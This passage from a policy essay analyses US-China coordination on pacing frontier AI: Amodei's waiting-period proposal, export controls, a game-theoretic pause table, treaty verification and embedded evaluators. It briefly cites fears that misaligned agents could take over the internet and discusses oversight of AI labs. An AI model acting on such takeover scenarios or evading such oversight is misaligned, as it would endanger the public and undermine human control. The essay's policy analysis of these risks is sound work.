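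The White House also announced an AI incident channel and a dialogue with China that month, during President Xi's state visit. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

An incident channel is most useful in an emergency. If Chinese agents accidentally broke into an American hospital's network, officials in Washington might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation from Beijing could prevent retaliation. Over time, the reports could also change what each government thinks about the shared hazard.

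This matters because the two governments worry about different things. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement but think it will not take off for a long time. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes and social unrest. A government that doesn't expect a crisis has little reason to slow down. Chan sees possible common ground in cyberattacks and runaway systems, the kind of dangers that incident reports would document.

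The United States and China have one modest precedent, their November 2024 agreement not to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI (Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, 2026). Neither had much to gain from handing over those decisions, so the agreement is closer to a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons than to a limit on how fast AI is developed. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the September talks go further by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

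| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | A request to the US government | Beliefs about rivals, if it leads to better verification |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic and OpenAI, with limited access | Beliefs about rivals |
| Coordination among democracies | Proposed, with legal obstacles | The gain from speeding up, and the shared hazard |
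| Four levels of global agreement | Proposed | Shared hazard; at the higher levels, also the fear of losing |
| Five legislative principles | An outline for a law | The gain from speeding up, and the shared hazard |
| White House Accord | Signed but voluntary | Shared hazard, through safety work; nothing binding |
| Incident channel and dialogue | Announced in September | Beliefs about the hazard and the rival; nothing binding |

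None of these proposals pays the laggard to hold back, and Amodei wants to make the laggard weaker.

### Slowing down while pulling ahead

Amodei asks American companies to slow down and the American government to widen the lead over China. He supports restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, acting against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres, and protecting against theft and distillation. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he considers a lead "as large as possible" a key part of pacing because it gives democracies breathing room.

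This is sensible if China won't slow down. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days and China carried on as before, two to four waits would use up the lead. A longer lead would allow more waits. The United States also has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with China's 15 percent, according to The Korea Times. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic credits this advantage partly to export controls.

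Amodei also thinks that widening the lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later, but this is harder to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a similar attitude in Beijing. When the columnist brought up US-Soviet nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

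The model by Roussel and colleagues shows both sides of the problem. The next table uses its formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty is the same as before. It shows how many times greater the harm from a disaster must be than the benefit of a safe win before each state will pause.

| Capability gap | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the leader pauses |
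|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Always pauses | 3.9 |

A wider lead makes it much easier for the leader to slow down alone and somewhat harder to get the laggard to join. So export controls fit Amodei's second step, in which the democracies slow down together, better than his third, which needs China's consent.

A smaller prize for winning would help more. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7 at a gap of 0.2, the laggard's figure drops from 3.6 to 2.2. American leaders could reduce the prize by credibly offering China a share of the benefits of advanced AI. The New Indian Express points out that Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" has the opposite effect. The newspaper's columnist adds that, in this model, the laggard stops racing when it takes the danger more seriously. He or she also complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and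 one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

Export controls may make the danger seem more remote to China. Chan thinks the Chinese view that takeoff is far away exists partly because China has limited access to computing power. Sun (2026) thinks tighter controls also strengthen the incentives behind Chinese AI, because companies short of resources depend more on the government and follow its priorities (*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*). If both are right, the controls slow Chinese development but also make Chinese leaders less interested in a pause.

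If Washington keeps its export controls whatever Beijing does, they give Beijing no reason to sign an agreement. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal, and China could avoid that penalty by agreeing to slow down. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement while keeping export controls in place. He could make these two aims more compatible by naming the restrictions the United States would lift in return for a verified slowdown.

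His timetable is also a problem because he worries that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, room to negotiate in three to five years may come too late, and the narrower agreements would have to come first.

### What can outsiders check?

Embedded evaluators at Anthropic get a desk, a badge, a company laptop and roughly the same access as the company's risk team. HK01 reports that they can talk to staff and publish their own judgements about risks, incidents and the access they received. Anthropic can remove material for a few reasons, such as national security, legal privilege or trade secrets, but not because a finding is embarrassing. If a removal affects a conclusion, the evaluators can say so.

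Someone with access to a company's records could check many of its promises. They could confirm, for example, that a training run stopped on the announced date, or that the company tested a model before its researchers began to use it. But evaluators can see only the companies that let them in, so an evaluator at a company in San Francisco can't report on what a laboratory in Hangzhou is doing.

The Cold War treaties that Amodei and his critics invoke relied instead on observation from a distance. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because they were hard to detect from abroad, and both superpowers continued them. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, Amodei's model for a speed limit, capped missile launchers, which satellites could count. The first agreement didn't limit the number of warheads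 on each missile, and both sides added more.

These treaties were useful, but they redirected the competition as well as restraining it, because both sides put more effort into what they had agreed not to count. An AI treaty could have the same effect. If it capped the computing power used to train a model, developers would look for ways to get more capability from the same amount. Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs.

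A SALT-style agreement for AI would be harder to verify than the original arms agreements, because nobody can photograph a rate of self-improvement. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes when seen from outside. Even developers have difficulty measuring the rate. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, but that doesn't mean research goes five times as fast, since people may still spend most of their time choosing experiments and checking results.

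Amodei's waiting period partly avoids this difficulty. An evaluator would only have to establish when a company finished training a model and when that model first worked on a successor, without measuring the rate. Company logs should show both dates. The speed limit is therefore much easier to verify inside a cooperative American company than in a country that admits no inspectors.

Countable inputs may be the only realistic starting point for an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It would cap the number of calculations used in training and verify the caps by tracking AI chips. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so, like missiles, they are easier to count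 than research progress.

Even if governments could count each other's chips, they would still have to agree on how many each country may have. The United States now has five times as much computing power as China. If both were limited to China's current level, the United States would have to give up four fifths of its computing power. If both halved what they have, the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage. The United States would probably reject the equal limit, and China would probably reject the proportional one.

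### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want him to design the rules. He argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He thinks Amodei wants the government to require rivals to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does.

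Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and they face large fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

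Amodei has since answered part of this. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants the law to require evaluators, opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and would let American states go further than federal law in most areas. Karpf exaggerates when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had already asked governments in September to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment.

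A rule can also be good for the public and convenient for the company that proposed it. One way to tell whether Anthropic is only asking rivals to copy it is to look for restrictions it doesn't already follow. Parts of the plan would restrain Anthropic too, since the 60-to-90-day wait is at least four times as long as its own, and a government that could block unsafe models could block Claude.

But Amodei's reply doesn't settle who hires and pays the evaluators. The New Indian Express observes that bank examiners work for the regulator, not the bank. An American agency could choose the evaluators and charge all frontier developers for the cost, as some bank regulators charge banks. The evaluators would then have less to lose by publishing something that Anthropic disliked.

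That would give the agency a lot of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, considers the regulator the weak point of the November plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The worry is plausible, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March. Companies would need a right to appeal to the courts, and judges would have to rule unusually quickly to decide a case before a 90-day wait ended.
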